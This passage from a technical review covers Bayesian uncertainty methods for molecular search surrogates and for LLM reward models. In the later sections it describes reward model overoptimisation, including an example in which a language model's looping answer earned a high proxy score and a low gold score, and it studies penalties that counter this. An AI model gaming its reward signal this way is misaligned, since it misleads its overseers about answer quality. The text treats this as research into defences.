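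| Gaussian process trained jointly with T5 adapters and projection layer | 42.6% |

The earlier finding that general-purpose features perform worse than fingerprints holds for newer models in the frozen rows, but not in the last two rows. Nearly all of the improvement came from the projection layer, which rearranges the features without changing the language model. The adapters added only 1.5 points. General-purpose features seem to contain useful chemical information in a form that a standard kernel cannot use.

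The jointly trained surrogate did better than the LoRA surrogate with a Laplace posterior on all 19 problems and found more than twice as many top candidates overall. Even a Gaussian process on frozen T5 features beat the LoRA surrogate built on T5 in 85% of cases. This result may not contradict the benefit of fine-tuning that Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) found, because they used a Laplace approximation both with and without fine-tuning. The comparison here also changes the type of surrogate, and most of its problems involve reactions.

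Ranković and Schwaller also measured prediction and uncertainty separately, which is the closest thing to the missing control. They trained each surrogate on 60 candidates and tested it on the rest. R² measures the accuracy of the predicted means, and is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The second figure in each cell is the average negative log predictive density, the counterpart of the NLL for numerical predictions. It depends on both the predicted means and the standard deviations, and lower is better.

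| Surrogate | Redoxmer | Solvation | Kinase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, fingerprints | 0.73 / −0.51 | 0.77 / −0.36 | −0.02 / 1.41 |
| Gaussian process, frozen T5-Chem | 0.85 / 47.0 | 0.69 / 174.2 | −0.02 / 1.67 |
| LoRA on T5-Chem with Laplace | 0.86 / 16.6 | 0.79 / 73.7 | 0.45 / 21.6 |
| Gaussian process trained jointly with T5-Chem | 0.89 / −0.02 | 0.73 / 2.86 | 0.41 / 12.8 |

The LoRA surrogate predicted about as accurately as the jointly trained one, and slightly more accurately on solvation and kinase, but its uncertainties were much worse. A score of 73.7 means the squared errors averaged roughly 150 times the predicted variance, so a typical error was about 12 standard deviations. A few extreme predictions may account for much of the averages, but a surrogate that underestimates its errors this badly will leave promising candidates like B untested. The better optimiser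 had similar accuracy and better uncertainties, so the table supports the idea that variances matter independently of accuracy.

This overconfidence is the opposite of Laplace-LoRA's failure on the ARC questions, where the posterior was too wide. If the estimate of σ² shrank along with the training errors, that would explain the overconfidence, but the published results do not include the fitted values of σ².

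The kinase column shows why a surrogate shouldn't be judged by its uncertainty alone. The Gaussian process on fingerprints has the best density there but an R² of about zero. It had learned nothing about the molecules and reported suitably wide uncertainties, so using it to guide the search would be little better than choosing at random.

In a separate analysis of 14 frozen representations on the Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, the success of the search had a correlation of 0.78 with R² and 0.92 with the smoothness of the fitted function, measured as the kernel's length scale divided by the average distance between points. Accuracy is therefore only part of what makes a good surrogate, even when every surrogate is a Gaussian process.

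### Learning the acquisition rule directly

The surrogate's posterior is only a means of computing the acquisition score, so one can try to learn the score without it. Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery*, train a classifier on the language model's features for this purpose. Let u be the amount by which a tested molecule exceeds some threshold, or zero if it falls short. The classifier outputs a number π between 0 and 1 and minimises the average of

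−u log π − log(1 − π)

For molecules with the same features and an average u of U, setting the derivative to zero gives π/(1 − π) = U. The classifier's odds therefore estimate the expected improvement. If the threshold is 5 and two such molecules scored 4 and 7, their values of u are 0 and 2, so U is 1 and the best π is 0.5.

This estimate averages over results already seen, so in an untested region it depends entirely on how the classifier extrapolates. Chen and colleagues restore some exploration with a tree of classifiers. The first classifier splits the candidates into a promising and an unpromising group, further classifiers split those groups again, and the search gives a bonus to groups with few tested molecules. The classifiers start training from a shared starting point because each group contains so few examples.

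The six single-goal problems from Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) were rerun with ten starting molecules, 100 rounds and 15 repetitions. Averaged over problems and frozen features, the tree method came closer to the best molecule than Gaussian processes, the Laplace network and two methods that use a single classifier. When each method used its own best features, the Laplace network was slightly ahead on the laser problem. Fine-tuning T5-Chem improved the Laplace network's results, but they were still worse than the tree method's results with frozen features. The Laplace network took the most computing time, especially when scoring candidates with a fine-tuned model.

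So a method with no weight posterior beat the Laplace surrogates on most of the problems that had been used to argue for them. The tree explains only part of this advantage. In a test with frozen MolFormer features, the best tree scored 80.1 on a scale that summarises progress over the whole search, and a single classifier without splits scored 78.1.

Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that language models help only after training on chemistry. Their best results on solvation, kinase and photoswitches came from features from models without such training. This and the projection-layer result suggest that general-purpose features performed poorly partly because of the surrogates that used them.

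### Laplace surrogates for docking millions of molecules

Drug discovery now draws on much larger lists of molecules, with suppliers offering billions that they could make on demand. Docking programs simulate how well a molecule fits a protein. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Laplace approximation for this setting but applies it only to the last layer of a small network. The network has hidden layers of 512 and 128 units, and in the main experiments it takes frozen T5-Chem features as input.

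They mention both block-diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature, but the choice makes essentially no difference for this posterior. K-FAC is exact for a single linear layer trained with squared error, and the posterior covers only about 128 weights, few enough to store the full covariance anyway.

The BoBA method also avoids scoring the whole library in each round. It groups similar molecules into clusters and picks one using each cluster's average result plus a bonus that shrinks as the cluster receives more tests. It scores only the molecules in that cluster, using an upper confidence bound, and docks the 5,000 with the highest scores. Over 20 rounds, it docks 100,000 molecules, or 2% of a library of five million. With many clusters, this selection rule found nearly as many of the 100 best molecules as a search that scored the whole library. Rules that explored at random did much worse.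 Uncertainty clearly helped in choosing clusters, though it came from counting tests and not from the Laplace posterior.

Haddadnia and colleagues also directly compared uncertainty methods on three combinations of library and protein. They kept the features and acquisition rule the same and replaced the Laplace approximation with SWAG or Monte Carlo dropout. Laplace gave the best or most consistent results, most clearly when the search scored the whole library. The ranking varied more within clusters. This is better evidence for Laplace variances than any comparison between language models, but SWAG and dropout also change the predicted means, and there is again no greedy search to compare against. The comparison also concerns a last-layer posterior, so it does not support placing a posterior over LoRA weights.

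The adapters had to be dropped because they would have made the search too slow. On a library of 96 million molecules, computing the T5-Chem features once took 12,774 seconds, or about three and a half hours, on one high-end processor. The 20 rounds of a search over the full library took another 2,720 seconds. Refitting the adapters would change the features in every round, so the 20 rounds would need about 71 hours of forward passes, plus backward passes for the Jacobians.

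With 100 clusters, the search made about 100 times fewer predictions, but its running time fell only from 2,720 to 2,267 seconds. Forming the clusters took another 855 seconds, more than the time saved in a search for one protein. The clusters and features can be reused for other proteins, so clustering saves time only over several searches. With frozen features and a last-layer posterior, predictions already took little enough compute that scoring all 96 million molecules was feasible.

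## Reward models that penalise uncertain scores

A reward model gives each answer from a language model a single score for its quality. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

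where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 12 and 10.

Developers then use the scores to improve the language model's answers, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This resembles searching a list of molecules, except that nobody tests the chosen answer afterwards. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid an answer here, whereas in Bayesian optimisation it is a reason to try a candidate.

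### Why the highest score is often wrong

When a reward model scores many answers, it tends to have overrated the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error of the same size. The best-scoring of 10 answers then has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. On average, half of the winning score is error, but quality still improves as the number of answers grows.

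Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that with errors of this kind the quality must keep rising with the score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. One way to produce a fall is to make the errors much larger for some answers than for others. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them a 5:

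| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing a worthless one | Average winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.53 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Human labels were too expensive for measuring this effect, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled the comparisons for training smaller proxy reward models, and then judged the answers that the proxies selected. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

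d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

The simplest defence is to draw fewer answers. To study how much optimisation a given amount of data supports, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The improvement in the gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. By this rule, the number of answers drawn, n, can grow about in proportion to M. But increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the achievable improvement by only about 11%.

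### Computing the variance of a score

Laplace-LoRA is easier to apply to a reward model than to free-form text generation, because a reward model outputs one number instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A single backward pass per answer gives the gradient j of the score, and hence its variance jᵀΣj.

The curvature comes from the comparisons. If j₁ and j₂ are the gradients for the two answers and p is the predicted preference, one comparison contributes

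p(1 − p)(j₁ − j₂)(j₁ − j₂)ᵀ

The comparisons therefore constrain only differences between scores. A weight that raises every score equally has no curvature, so its variance stays at 1/λ. (Code that treats the two answers as separate examples, as K-FAC-expand treats token positions, would wrongly report some.)

This shared variance cannot affect which answer is better, but it can distort a penalty. Suppose two answers have variances of 0.04 and 9 without the shared part, so their standard deviations differ by 2.8. Adding a shared variance of 10 to each reduces that difference to 1.2, but the variances still differ by 8.96. A penalty based on the variance is therefore safer in this respect than one based on the standard deviation.

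### The test on a small proxy

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to this problem. Their language model was Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gold model was a LLaMA 7B reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with rank-8 adapters. The proxy learned from the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Laplace-LoRA then gave each proxy score r a variance Λ, and the selection used one of two penalised scores:

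r − kΛ or r − k√Λ

(The paper's symbols for the two are swapped.) Suppose the worthless answers in the example have a variance of 9 and the others 0.04. With k = 1, the variance penalty lowers the worthless answers' score from 5 to −4, below all the others. The standard-deviation penalty lowers it only to 2, so they still score highest, and a k of about 2 is needed to remove them.

Yang and colleagues (2024) drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. To estimate the result for a smaller n, they averaged over every possible choice of n answers from the 12,500. This average has a simple formula once the answers are sorted by score. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both forms of the penalty gave considerably better gold scores and performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. The paper plots these results as curves of normalised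 scores and gives no table, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

They tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. In an appendix they also tried values up to 30, and large penalties did more harm with the standard deviation than with the variance. They describe no separate set of prompts for choosing k, and someone without a gold model could not pick the best curve afterwards. The prior precision λ matters less here than for calibration, because a different k can largely compensate for a poor choice of λ.

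Yang and colleagues (2024) also trained several proxies with different random seeds and averaged their scores. This ensemble did much better than a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. But the plain ensemble had no penalty for disagreement between its members, so the comparison does not show that penalising Laplace variance works better than penalising disagreement. The combined method does not use disagreement either. It treats the members' errors as independent, so five members with a variance of 4 each give an average with a variance of 0.8, whether their scores are identical or far apart.

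Avoiding the fall in the gold score is weak evidence that the variances are high where the reward model is wrong. A large penalty made of random numbers would also avoid the fall, because it would make the selection random. In the example, random selection gives an average quality of 0.50 at every n, compared with 0.00 for unpenalised selection at n = 1,000. A stricter test is whether penalised selection gives higher quality than unpenalised selection does at its best n, where the quality is 0.82 in the example.

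The paper opens with an example from reinforcement learning in which an overoptimised model, asked for a company that gives back to its community, produced a long loop of phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The proxy reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it −0.9. The conclusion states that Laplace-LoRA also helps in reinforcement learning, but the paper presents no results for that.

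### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for k. In reinforcement learning, a coefficient β usually sets the cost of moving away from the original language model. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of a score with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. For a Gaussian score, the worst case is

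mean − variance/(2β)

With β = 0.1, this gives k = 5. They acknowledge that the two penalties need not have the same β, and best-of-n sampling has no such coefficient. This value of k also assumes that the variance is calibrated, whereas tuning k by experiment can compensate for an error in the variance's scale.

The same paper has a second derivation, which averages over the uncertain reward and *adds* variance/(2β). Bayesian reasoning alone therefore does not require a penalty. Ranking answers by their posterior means puts the answer with the highest expected quality first. Suppose quality has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answer A scores 2 with an error variance of 0.1, and answer B scores 3 with an error variance of 2. Their expected qualities are 2/1.1 = 1.82 and 3/3 = 1, so A ranks first without any penalty, because the prior shrinks the less reliable score further towards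 zero.

Yang and colleagues (2024) leave this step out of Laplace-LoRA here because they again trained without weight decay. The penalty may work partly by making up for the missing shrinkage.

### Errors that the variance misses

A penalty changes the ranking of answers only if their variances differ, and improves it only if the variances are larger for answers that the reward model overrates. For example, a reward model might have one weight for length and one for accuracy, with each feature equal to +1 or −1. If the better answer in every training comparison is both longer and more accurate, the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With a curvature of 100 along the direction (1, 1) and λ = 1, a long and accurate answer has a variance of 2/101 ≈ 0.02, while a long and inaccurate one has a variance of 2. The penalty is therefore correctly larger for the inaccurate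 answer, whose score depends on the unconstrained difference.

Suppose the labellers also prefer long answers when those answers are wrong. The comparisons then constrain both weights, and the long, inaccurate answer gets a high score with a small variance. All the plausible weights near the checkpoint share the error, and more labels of the same kind would make the posterior even narrower. This problem cannot show up in the gold-model experiments, where the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

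A small proxy can also fail to represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one. If its internal activations are nearly the same for both, their scores, gradients and variances will be too, so no value of k can separate the two answers.

Ensembles have a related weakness, since their members can make the same mistakes. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, a 2024 paper on summarisation, optimising the average score of several LoRA reward models caused overoptimisation, even though the models had been trained to differ. Penalising disagreement between them removed the overoptimisation. The paper warns that such a penalty may also keep the language model away from good but unfamiliar answers.

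### Later uncertainty-aware reward models

None of the later papers below tests a Laplace posterior over a reward model's LoRA weights, though three test other Laplace approximations. The direct evidence for such a posterior therefore still comes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia proxy.

*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the largest models, comparing four uncertainty methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork models already trained to judge answers. The methods are a last-layer Laplace approximation, an ensemble of 20 small output networks, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout. Models score higher if they are confident when they rank two answers correctly and unsure when they don't. Last-layer Laplace did best in most settings, but the small output networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting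 model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method. The study includes neither best-of-n sampling nor reinforcement learning, so it does not show which method would best prevent overoptimisation.

*RewardUQ* also uses a Laplace posterior that differs from the standard one. It omits the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature to save computation. That factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it makes the data's contribution at least four times too large, but it keeps the curvature from vanishing when the model becomes confident. The formulas average the loss when finding the checkpoint but sum it in the curvature, with the same λ in both. As a result, the two steps imply priors whose precisions differ by a factor of N, or about 62,000 on UltraFeedback.

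Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used last-layer Laplace on a Pythia-70M reward model to choose which answers to compare next. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting reached an average accuracy of 59.7% over three runs, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the accuracies were 63.5% and 54.9% in a single run. The best setting in that run chose rival answers for their high predicted scores and gave no weight to the variance of the comparison, so the gain is not clear evidence that the variances helped.

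The third test, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), used simulated robots and mazes instead of language. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 comparisons. Their method, which updates a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space after each comparison, matched or beat ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of language models.

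*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) represents uncertainty in the reward model's outputs, without a posterior over its weights. The variational in-context reward model takes example comparisons in its prompt and adapts its scores to the preferences they show. For each answer it outputs a utility u and a confidence s. Together, the outputs for two answers define a Beta distribution over the probability that the first is better. Its mean is σ(u₁ − u₂), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and its concentration τ grows with the two confidences.

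The training loss rewards a high probability for the preferred answer and penalises departures from a uniform distribution with strength λ/N (this λ is not a prior precision). On RM-Bench, the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-4B rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model without examples scored 70.2%. The benefit was clearer when Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in some of the examples, as the model's choices shifted roughly in proportion. Without the penalty, the choices followed the reversals much less accurately, with an average gap of 25 percentage points instead of 10 at N = 32.

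They also prove that the penalty prevents the ideal predicted probability from reaching 1. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the loss for a single comparison is lowest at a mean of 0.988 and τ = 82. These values are the same for every training comparison, whether its answers are familiar or unusual, so the theorem gives no reason to expect less confidence where the reward model is wrong.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, their reward model led to 53.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for checking the final answers exactly. The reward was u multiplied by a confidence factor, which was a positive function of s. This lowers the reward of an uncertain answer when u is positive but raises it when u is negative. If u is −2, for example, reducing the confidence factor from 1 to 0.5 raises the reward from −2 to −1. An uncertainty penalty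 like that of Yang and colleagues (2024) would lower the reward whether u is positive or negative.
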